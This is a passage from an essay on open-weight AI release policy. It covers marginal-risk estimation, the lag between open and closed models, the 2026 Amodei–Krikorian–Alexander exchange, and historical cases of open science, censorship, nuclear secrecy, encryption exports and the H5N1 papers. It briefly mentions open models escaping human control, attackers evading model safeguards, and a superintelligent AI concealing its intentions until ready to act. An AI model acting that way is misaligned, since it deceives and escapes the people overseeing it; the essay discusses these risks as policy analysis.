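Their favourable view of software also needs some qualification now that AI can search for flaws. Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), points out that defenders have to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Defenders also hesitate to use unreliable AI tools on the critical systems that attackers are likely to target. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that suggests the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Patches are still a better remedy than most fields have, provided that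 people install them.

### How to estimate marginal risk

An open model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if the same explanation is in the public library. Kapoor and colleagues therefore assess marginal risk, the harm that an open release adds to what people could already do. They propose six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, what resources they have and how they would go about it.
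2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They tried the procedure on two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models let people with no expertise produce pictures of a particular person, often on an ordinary laptop, and people had already used them to harm others.

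The February 2024 conclusion about software rested on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance. It therefore needs to be reassessed with each new generation of models.

Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies therefore showed neither that open models add risk nor that the added risk is small.

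The calculation at the centre of the procedure can be written as:

marginal harm = harm with the release − harm without it − harm that better-equipped defenders prevent

The numbers in this example are invented. Criminals break into the computers of small firms 1,000 times a year, at a total cost of $50 million. If defences stayed the same, the release of an open model would raise this to 1,400 break-ins and $70 million. But security teams would use the same model to find and fix weaknesses, preventing 300 of those break-ins and saving $15 million. The marginal harm of the release would be 70 − 50 − 15, or $5 million a year. If the teams prevented 500 break-ins, the release would reduce harm by $5 million a year.

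The last term should include only protection that depends on the release. If the firms could have got the same protection from a closed model, the $15 million is excluded and the marginal harm is $20 million.

The answer also depends on what the release is compared with. If a similar open model is already available, the harm without the new release might be $68 million, and the new developer can truthfully say that its model adds very little. But if ten developers in a row each add $5 million to the harm and compare their model only with the one before, the yearly total rises by $50 million. Shevlane and Dafoe try to avoid this problem by disregarding the excuse that somebody else will publish soon and asking researchers which decision they would want the whole field to make. Yet a single developer doesn't decide for the field, and if others are going to publish anyway, holding back may sacrifice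 the benefits of release without preventing any harm.

The marginal harm from rare disasters is harder to estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release raises the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and that better-equipped defenders prevent 5 per cent of the deaths. Expected deaths rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, defenders prevent 100 of them, and the marginal harm is 900 deaths a year. If the chance rose only to 1.1 in 10,000, the marginal harm would be 45 deaths a year. No experiment could distinguish these two small probabilities, so two careful people can follow the same procedure and disagree by a factor of twenty.

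Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is not enough on its own to settle whether a model should be released. It covers only threats that somebody has thought of, and it doesn't compare the harm of release with the benefits or with the downsides of withholding the model.

### The argument from delay

If open models trail closed ones by some months, defenders can use each new capability before attackers can download it. Alexander puts the gap at about six months and thinks it limits the danger of open models that escape human control, as long as the closed models are under control. People would have those months to study the problem and prepare, with help from the better closed models. In Bostrom's terms, a period of vulnerability begins when somebody discovers a dangerous capability and ends when protection becomes affordable. Delay helps if defenders can make protection affordable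 before an open model with that capability is released.

Whether they can depends on how long they take to find the weaknesses, fix them and get people to install the fix. Suppose these steps take four, four and eight weeks for a common piece of software, or sixteen weeks in total. A six-month lag would leave ten weeks to spare, but a three-month lag, which is Raschka's estimate, would leave users exposed for about three weeks. Owners of old equipment that nobody updates would remain exposed however long the lag.

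Suppose defenders needed two years to prepare vaccines, masks and air filters, and started when a dangerous biological capability first appeared in a closed model. If open-weight models matched that capability six months later, people would be exposed for eighteen months. A one-year lag would still leave them exposed for a year. A few months' delay therefore helps little in biology unless defenders began preparing long before the capability appeared.

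Defenders also need access to the better model during the interval. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, its version with fewer safeguards, only to approved customers. A large software company with access can fix its product for everyone who uses it, but a small clinic without access cannot use the model to check the programs it wrote for itself. The interval also helps defenders only if attackers don't already have the capability through a stolen copy or a closed model whose safeguards they have learned to evade.

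An average lag can also mislead, because open models may catch up sooner in some fields than in others. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Defenders in that field had almost no head start, even if general benchmarks showed a longer lag.

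### Amodei, Krikorian and Alexander

Dario Amodei answered the July letter in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. Reports had suggested that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei said that neither he nor the company had ever advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

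He thought such a ban would address neither of the dangers that worry him most. One is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. It could do this with a model trained in secret, whatever software American firms used. The other is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He believes open-weight models may carry a higher risk of this, for the reasons critics usually give, but restricting legitimate American businesses is unlikely to stop terrorists and criminals.

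Amodei instead called for tighter controls on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He said the tests would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate because it too would suffer from a biological attack.

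He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He feared, for example, that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

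Tests may not be able to settle them. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help some state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

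Amodei also doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails a test. Alexander finds the phrase about models without dangerous capabilities ambiguous, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If failing prevented publication, Amodei's proposal could effectively ban the most capable open models until somebody found safeguards that survive release. He mentions research on new training methods that might provide such safeguards.

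Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a warning from David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Compulsory tests could have that effect if they were expensive, though the exemption for less capable models would spare most small developers.

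Mozilla signed the letter. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian (2026), questions how well a closed developer's control prevents misuse. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path" because nobody could monitor abuse or revoke access. Krikorian replies that the power to revoke access comes from the API contract, so it applies only to the company's own customers. He says the people Amodei fears were never customers and can choose from two million models on Hugging Face, and that most companies that publish frontier-class weights are beyond the US government's reach. He also argues that the software around a model determines much of what it does, since the same model can run a fraudulent call centre or a medical advice line.

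Krikorian is right that Anthropic cannot make the world safe by keeping its own weights private while others publish equally capable ones. Amodei reasons similarly that an American ban would not reach the likely attackers. But a fraudster who wants the best available model may well pay for a closed one, and the company can then cut him off, so it goes too far to say that the attackers were never customers. The two million existing models do not make the next release harmless, since most of them are far less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Their number matters only if some of them can already give an attacker the help that the new model would.

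Alexander calls himself neutral. He doubts that open release of frontier models can last, but he would wait for events to show this before trying to ban it. He thinks people resist paying to prevent a disaster and then overreact after the first small one, so he would save his political effort for dangers that give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that conceals its intentions until it is ready to act. Criminal hacking does give warning, and although it might cost billions of dollars, he expects governments to step in long before the internet collapses.

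He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, where the median attack on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an anthrax letter that kills two people instead of one will be enough to alarm governments. But the median gives little information about the worst case, which is what concerns Bostrom and Amodei.

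The best objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that none may occur between the mild stage and the catastrophic one. If attempts happened at random about once every five years and the interval lasted two years, the chance of a warning would be 33 per cent. But he expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and at one attempt a year the chance would rise to 86 per cent. He also thinks that hacking alone will get governments' attention.

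Even a quick ban would leave every model published before it in circulation. Alexander's plan is therefore safest if models improve in small steps, so that the model used in the first alarming attack is not much more dangerous than the attack itself. He would accept the risk because he thinks the defenders of open weights have a point about freedom. He fears that without open models, people may depend on a few companies for the most important technology in their lives.

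## Open science, censorship and secrecy in history

Until about 1600, Europeans who studied nature had good reasons to keep their findings secret. Alchemists believed ordinary people should not have powerful knowledge, while craftsmen hid their recipes and merchants their trade routes from competitors. By 1700, scholars across Europe were publishing their discoveries and disputing who had made them first. Within another century or so, incomes in north-western Europe had begun a long rise that later spread to most of the world. This history is the obvious place to look for evidence that open science makes societies healthier, and economic historians disagree about whether the publishing helped cause the growth.

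### Why princes paid for open science

David (2001), in *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’*, explains the new openness by looking at who paid the scholars. The new scientific methods do not explain it, since companies use the same methods in secret. Kings and nobles hired mathematicians partly for practical work such as surveying and gunnery, and a ruler who gained a military advantage this way might well want to keep it secret. But they also hired scholars for prestige, as they did painters and poets, and discoveries brought prestige only if other people heard about them. When Galileo discovered moons around Jupiter in 1610, he named them after the Medici, the ruling family of Florence, and then urged the Grand Duke to send telescopes to other rulers so that they could see the moons for themselves.

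On David's account, openness began as a way for experts to prove their worth to patrons who could not assess it. Patrons could judge a portrait, but few could follow a mathematical proof, which made it harder to choose whom to hire. Hiring a fraud or a heretic risked embarrassment, so patrons came to rely on the opinions of other mathematicians. Scholars sought their peers' approval by writing to one another about their results, setting problems in public and competing for prizes. David finds that these habits spread from the middle of the sixteenth century.

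Europe also had many courts, and few patrons paid a scholar enough to keep him from looking for others. Competition between patrons let scholars bargain for more money and independence. In 1666 both Louis XIV of France and the king of Poland offered well-paid positions to the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani, and the Grand Duke responded by making him court mathematician. David contrasts this with imperial China, which had many talented scholars but a single political authority, and did not develop open science.

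Scholars founded the Royal Society in London in 1660, and the French state created its academy of sciences in 1666. By 1793 about 70 more official scientific bodies had followed their example. David sees these institutions as continuing, with more money, practices that the courts had already encouraged.

David calls open science a "fragile cultural legacy" of western Europe in the abstract of a later version, *Understanding the emergence of 'open science' institutions* (2004). His explanation gives a reason for the fragility. Princes who mainly wanted glory gained from publication, but the more useful a discovery was to them, the more reason they had to hide it. The Chinese companies that released AI models to win attention and adoption are in a similar position, with more reason to withhold their models as the models become more useful.

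### The Republic of Letters

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, argues in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (2017) that a "market for ideas" prepared the way for modern economic growth. In this market, scholars competed to persuade one another, and patrons rewarded those who succeeded. Its rules came from the Republic of Letters, as scholars called their international network of correspondence. Members gained a reputation by publishing, and they increasingly had to convince readers with experiments, observations and mathematics rather than quotations from Aristotle.

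New theories were not always better than old ones. In the late seventeenth century, German scientists proposed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. But the same competition that had spread the theory eventually led scientists to abandon it, after experiments by Antoine Lavoisier and his students showed it was wrong.

Mokyr thinks the market worked because conditions in Europe "combined political fragmentation with cultural unity", according to a passage from his book *A Culture of Growth* quoted in Econlib's *Ideas and Economic Growth*. A scholar who offended one ruler could find another and still reach readers across the continent.

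Open discussion could help an economy by explaining why inventions work. A dyer who knows only the recipe for a good blue has to find improvements by luck, but one who understands the chemistry can work out which steps to change. Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying the conditions for sustained growth through technological progress. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2025), he showed that innovations can keep building on one another only if people have scientific explanations of why they work, and he stressed that society must be open to new ideas.

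In *A Market for Ideas?* (2017), the historian Peer Vries accepts that Europe had a market for ideas but finds it harder to connect that market to economic growth. He points out that parts of Italy and central Europe took part in the Enlightenment without leading in growth, and that growth began decades later. Many inventions of the early Industrial Revolution came from craftsmen with no link to Enlightenment thought. The economist Deirdre McCloskey goes further and claims that science mattered little to most of the economy until the twentieth century.

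Mokyr replies that science did contribute to some early inventions, including the steam engine and gas lighting, and that the habit of experimenting spread well beyond scientists. Britain also had unusually many skilled mechanics who could turn principles into working machines. The reply is reasonable, but it makes open science one factor among several. Vries thinks it highly unlikely that the Enlightenment would have been enough on its own.

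### Wages, coal and empire

The Oxford economic historian Robert Allen thinks the prices of labour and fuel explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. In a passage Vries quotes, he says British manufacturers adopted machines such as the steam engine and the spinning jenny "because labour was expensive and coal was cheap". Suppose a machine costs £30 and saves 1,000 days of work. If a day's work costs a shilling, the machine saves £50 in wages and is worth buying. If a day's work costs sixpence, the machine saves only £25, and a manufacturer has no reason to buy it, however much science he knows. Inventors also have less reason to develop a machine that nobody will buy.

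Mokyr objects that British inventors improved many kinds of production, including some where wages and coal could not have been the reason, and that inventors elsewhere in Europe innovated under different conditions. Allen's explanation fits particular machines better than it fits the general increase in invention. The two accounts are compatible if science widened the range of things people could invent and prices determined which were profitable.

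In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz gives more weight to land and empire. He argues that the richest parts of China, around the lower Yangzi, were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century. Both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain escaped this shortage because it had conveniently located coal and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, where enslaved people grew much of the cotton and sugar. By his estimate, replacing American cotton with British wool in 1830 would have taken over 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland.

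Later work on wages counts against the claim that the two regions were equally prosperous. Allen and several colleagues found in 2011 that eighteenth-century workers in Chinese cities earned about as much as those in the poorer parts of Europe, and much less than workers in London or Amsterdam. Mokyr also rejects explanations based on empire. He argues that European technology made colonies possible, and asks why no Indian company conquered London if India and Britain were equally developed in 1750. This is a good reply to the idea that plunder started Europe's rise, but a weaker one to Pomeranz's point about land, since Europeans could have gained their lead through knowledge and then needed American land to keep growing.

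David and Mokyr both say that Europe's political fragmentation encouraged open science, but Mokyr also says that Europe's constant wars led its states to invest in better weapons and military organisation. Rivalry between states may therefore have produced both open science and economic growth, even if open science contributed little to the growth.

### Censorship in Italy

If openness helps knowledge grow, restricting it should do measurable damage. Italy led Europe in scholarship around 1500 and had fallen behind by 1700. In 1559, Pope Paul IV published the first Roman Index, a list of books Catholics were forbidden to read. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to estimate how much of the decline censorship caused.

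They listed scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, checked which of them the Church had censored, and counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues. They counted new editions separately, so the totals also reflect how often later publishers reprinted an author. The table gives the median number of publications per published scholar.

| | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
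|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |
| Spain and Portugal | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| All of Europe | 53 | 61 | 59 | 51 |

The fall in Spain and Portugal fits the censorship explanation, because Spain also enforced its bans strictly. But plague, wars, restrictive guilds and the shift of trade to the Atlantic could also have harmed scholarship in Italy.

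The censors tended to ban the best-known authors. Among scholars of 1470–1539, many of whom the Church banned after their deaths, the median censored author had roughly 1,200 publications, compared with 93 for all authors. By 1680–1749 the figures were about 170 and 27. Blasutto and de la Croix think the gap narrowed because talented people had moved to safer subjects. They mention Michelangelo Ricci, a capable mathematician in Rome who gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law.

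To separate censorship from Italy's other troubles, they built a mathematical model in which writers learn from the books of the previous generation. Let *r* be the ratio of unorthodox to orthodox books, and β the share of unorthodox books that the censors keep from readers. The ratio in the next period is then:

next *r* = (1 − β) × *r*²

The ratio is squared because writers read more of the more common kind of book and also inherit better examples of it. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that 52 per cent of authors were unorthodox before the Index and that the censors removed 18 per cent of unorthodox books. With these numbers, the formula lowers the unorthodox share from 52 per cent to 49, 43 and then 32 per cent, close to the 29 per cent they report for 1680–1750. Without censorship, the share would have risen to 54, 58 and then 65 per cent.

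Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar in Italy would have been 43 per cent higher, by one estimate. A logarithm compresses large differences, so this does not mean 43 per cent more books. Half of the effect comes from readers losing access to banned books, and half from people choosing safer work. By comparison, keeping Italian incomes at their 1470 level would have raised the measure by 12 per cent.

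These estimates depend heavily on the formula. It assumes that whichever kind of book starts slightly ahead eventually replaces the other completely, though real libraries kept both. As a result, when the two kinds start almost level, a mild ban can change which one dominates a whole country's scholarship. The evidence that censorship discouraged able people from unorthodox work is more convincing than the estimate of how much was lost, and Blasutto and de la Croix do not claim to have linked censorship to economic growth.

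### Academic freedom and patents

Patents are more directly connected to the economy. In *Academic freedom and innovation*, Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues (2024) compared 157 countries between 1900 and 2015, using an index of academic freedom that runs from 0 to 1. The index is based on ratings by more than 2,000 experts, who judged how freely scholars could choose their research, exchange findings and criticise the government, how independent universities were, and whether campuses were free of political surveillance.

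An increase of one standard deviation, about a third of the scale, was associated with 41 per cent more patent applications two years later. It was also associated with 29 per cent more citations of a country's patents by later patents, a common measure of patent quality.

The main analysis compares each country with itself over time and removes changes that affected every country in the same year. This controls for lasting differences between countries, such as geography, but cannot as easily separate the effects of several changes that happen in a country at once. When a dictatorship falls, for example, the new government may free the universities, open the country to trade and strengthen the courts within a few years, and any of these could lead to more patents.

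Audretsch and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of academic freedom on patents by predicting each country's academic freedom from how democratic it had been in earlier years, then using only the predicted part. This works if democracy affects patents only through academic freedom, and they acknowledge that some research has found a direct link. They also used past academic freedom to rule out that invention leads governments to free their universities. But twenty years of growing wealth may have given a country both freer universities five years ago and more patents today.

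These calculations gave increases in patent applications of 37 to 61 per cent, depending on the method. Audretsch and colleagues could add income, population and migration only for a smaller set of data. When they did, the main estimate fell from 41 to about 32 per cent, and one of the estimates based on democracy fell to about 25 per cent. The association is therefore fairly robust, but its size depends on which other factors the calculation includes.

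China is an exception, since it files more patents than almost any other country even though its academic freedom score was below 0.25 in 2021 and had fallen over the previous decade. Academic freedom is also broader than open science. A professor may be free to criticise the government while a company owns the results of her research.

If wealth promotes both open science and health, countries with open science will tend to be healthier even if openness itself has no effect. Suppose there are 50 rich countries and 50 poor ones. Among the rich countries, 80 per cent have open science and 80 per cent are healthy, while among the poor countries both figures are 20 per cent. Suppose also that within each group, openness makes no difference to health. Then 34 of the 50 countries with open science are healthy, compared with 16 of the 50 without it. Countries with open science are more than twice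 as likely to be healthy, entirely because they are more likely to be rich.

Comparing rich countries only with other rich countries would solve the problem in this example. Real countries differ in many more ways, some of which nobody has measured, and a healthy society may be what allows scientists to publish freely. The University of Luxembourg reported a prediction that the decline in academic freedom between 2011 and 2021 will reduce the world's capacity for innovation by 4 to 6 per cent. That prediction is reliable only if the association between academic freedom and innovation is causal.

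### Lysenko and the Soviet physicists

The Soviet Union allows a comparison of two sciences within one country. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, claimed that plants could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings, and promised to improve harvests quickly. He rejected genetics as a false capitalist science. His evidence was poor, and much of it came from questionnaires that collective farms filled in, but he had Stalin's support.

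The Soviet secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940. He died in prison in 1943. Lysenko announced at a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy in August 1948 that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Officials then closed genetics laboratories, dismissed geneticists and removed the subject from teaching. Lysenko kept much of his influence until Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, more than a decade after scientists in Cambridge worked out the structure of DNA.

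Lysenko published his claims widely, so secrecy had little to do with the case. Soviet biologists were not free to say in public that he was wrong, so publication did not correct errors the way Merton and Polanyi expected it to. Lysenko clearly damaged Soviet biology, but the damage to harvests is harder to estimate because forced collectivisation had already devastated farming, and the famine of 1932–33 came before he controlled biology.

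Soviet physicists tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and helped launch the first satellite in 1957. Much of their work was secret, and they too lived under Stalin. But the government badly wanted working weapons, and no official could declare a failed bomb test a success. Farming results varied with the weather and the soil, which made it easier for Lysenko to excuse failures. A closed society can do well at science if the results can be clearly tested and its rulers care whether the work succeeds.

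### Imperial Germany

Between 1901 and 1914, German scientists won more Nobel prizes in science than those of any other country. German universities trained students from around the world, and foreign scientists learned German to read the country's journals. David writes that from the mid-nineteenth century, competition between Germany's state-sponsored universities helped research scientists and graduate seminars gain a place there. This rivalry resembled the earlier competition between princely courts.

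Imperial Germany was less successful at holding power to account. The emperor chose the chancellor, who did not need the support of parliament. The Prussian government used an 1898 law to dismiss Leo Arons, a physicist at the University of Berlin, for belonging to the Social Democratic Party. German troops killed tens of thousands of Herero and Nama people in what is now Namibia between 1904 and 1908.

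Open science also made states more dangerous in war. Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, a process that now helps feed billions of people. During the First World War, Germany used it to make explosives for its army after the British navy cut off nitrate imports. Haber also directed the first large chlorine gas attack, in 1915.

Germany was successful at expanding knowledge, and its people shared in some of the benefits, including rising wages and state sickness insurance from 1883. But decades of open research did not give its parliament control of the army, so anyone who expects open AI models to disperse power needs to explain how they would do so.

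### What secret programmes achieved

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, began in 1942 and tested its first weapon in July 1945. It built on discoveries that physicists in several countries had published before the war. Secrecy slowed the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists to know only what their own tasks required. But Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on regular meetings where its scientists could discuss one another's problems, so the laboratory depended on a limited form of open science.

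In the early 1970s, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept the discovery secret until 1997 and is not known to have used it much. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University discovered and published the same basic idea in 1976. Almost all of the public benefit came from the published version, which other researchers developed and which now protects most internet payments.

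Secrecy can also hide disasters from the people they affect. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the government did not admit the truth until Boris Yeltsin did so in 1992.

### Nuclear secrecy

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on splitting uranium atoms, because he feared Germany would use it to make a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive.

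American journals agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on nuclear fission. The policy probably helped conceal an American finding that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists concluded that it could not and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

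After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The law also prevented the United States from sharing such information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested its own weapon in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. In 1979 the American government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

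Secrecy delayed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not prevent it. Only nine countries have them today, in large part because plutonium and enriched uranium are difficult to produce. Inspectors can look for the large plants that make these materials. Computing power similarly limits who can train a frontier AI model, but it limits who can run one much less.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

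By the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet Union was building better weapons with American research. In August 1982 the Defense Department intervened at an engineering conference in San Diego, and speakers withdrew about 100 papers. The National Academy of Sciences had asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine the problem. The panel published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, that autumn.

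The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but that very little of the damage came from open scientific communication. Spying, legal purchases and illegal exports mattered more. It recommended keeping most university research free of restrictions and protecting a few areas well. For research between fully open and classified, it proposed limited controls only if all of these conditions held:

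- the field was moving quickly from basic science to applications;
- the technology had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques;
- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near future;
- the United States was the only source, or other friendly countries that had the information protected it equally well.

President Reagan adopted much of this approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It said that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should classify any research it needed to control. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that the policy still applied.

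NSDD-189 supports publishing academic papers about AI more clearly than it supports publishing frontier models. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and distinguishes it from industrial development and production. A commercial model is closer to an industrial product. However, the panel's last condition weakens the case for stopping American companies from releasing weights, because Chinese developers already publish comparable models.

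### Encryption exports

Until 1996, the American government controlled exports of strong encryption software as it did exports of weapons. Companies could generally sell only weakened versions abroad, with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and the 128-bit key that Netscape's web browser used within the United States has about 300 septillion times as many. In August 1995, a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version of Netscape in about eight days, using computers he had access to at work and at universities.

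Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile, his supporters published the program's source code as a printed book, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code, and federal judges ruled in 1996 and 1999 that such code was protected speech. The government removed most of its restrictions on exporting encryption in January 2000.

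Strong encryption made online shopping and banking much safer. It also made some criminals' messages unreadable to the police, who still complain about it. The export rules also did lasting harm, because many programs continued to support the weakened codes long after anyone needed them. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using those codes on many websites.

Defenders of open weights often compare their case to that of encryption, which does show how hard software is to contain once people abroad have it. But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, so its good outcome is weaker evidence about a model that can also find flaws in other people's computers.

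### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. That December the American government's biosecurity advisers recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

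Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics answered that a laboratory accident or an attack could start a pandemic, and that few officials could act on the information. Nobody had a system for giving the details to legitimate researchers while withholding them from everyone else.

In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The American advisers then considered revised versions and in March voted to support full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, and he obtained one under protest.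 Both papers had appeared in full by June.

No known attack has followed from the papers, but such attacks may be so rare that a decade without one proves little. By the time the advisers saw the papers, Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and editors and reviewers had read the details. The dispute led governments to intervene earlier in the research process. In 2012 the American government began to require reviews of some of the riskiest research while it was still under way, and from 2014 to 2017 it stopped funding new experiments that might make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous.

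## Natural experiments on openness in science and technology

Open societies might do better for many reasons, which are hard to separate by comparing whole countries. Economists have therefore studied cases in which a war, a court settlement or a shortage of money suddenly changed who could use a piece of knowledge. Most of these studies count follow-on work, such as later papers and patents, and most find more of it when access is easier. The exceptions help to show which kinds of access matter.

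### The boycott of German and Austrian scientists

When the First World War began in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with those in the Central Powers, mainly Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists continued the separation with a boycott until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) estimated how much the separation reduced scientific research.

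The stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each journal as it arrived show how much the First World War delayed foreign research. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. Germany sent 174 delegates to the mathematicians' congress of 1908 and none to those of 1920 and 1924, because the organisers did not invite any.

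Scientists on each side soon cited far less of the other's recent work. The share of such citations fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations of research from home. Iaria and colleagues conclude that most scientists did not know about the enemy's new papers. Hostility is a less likely explanation, because they went on citing the enemy's prewar papers much as before.

Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that had not, because comparing research before and after 1914 would not separate the effects of losing access to that research from the war's many other disruptions to science. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to work from the countries that became the enemy, mostly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country,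 but the biochemists lost access to much more of what they had been reading.

Suppose American biochemists published 0.45 papers each a year in top journals before the war and 0.20 afterwards, while biologists went from 0.40 to 0.30. The calculation is then:

effect of lost access = (0.20 − 0.45) − (0.30 − 0.40) = −0.15 papers a year

The biologists' decline of 0.10 represents the war's general disruption, which presumably affected the biochemists too. Subtracting it from the biochemists' decline leaves the part that came from losing German research. The individual figures are invented, but the result matches Iaria and colleagues' estimate of 0.15 fewer papers a year, or a third of the biochemists' output.

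The actual calculation covers 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. It compares each scientist's output with their own earlier output, removes changes that affected everyone in the same year, and adjusts for how output usually changes over a career. It also uses the exact degree to which each field in each country had relied on enemy research. Italian physicists, who had relied on it especially heavily, published 55 per cent less than they would have if they had relied on leading research from Italy.

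All of this assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if scientific contact had continued. Nobody can observe that, but Iaria and colleagues tested the likeliest ways in which it could be false:

- If the dependent fields had already been declining, the war would get the blame for an older trend. In fact they had been improving relative to the others until 1913.
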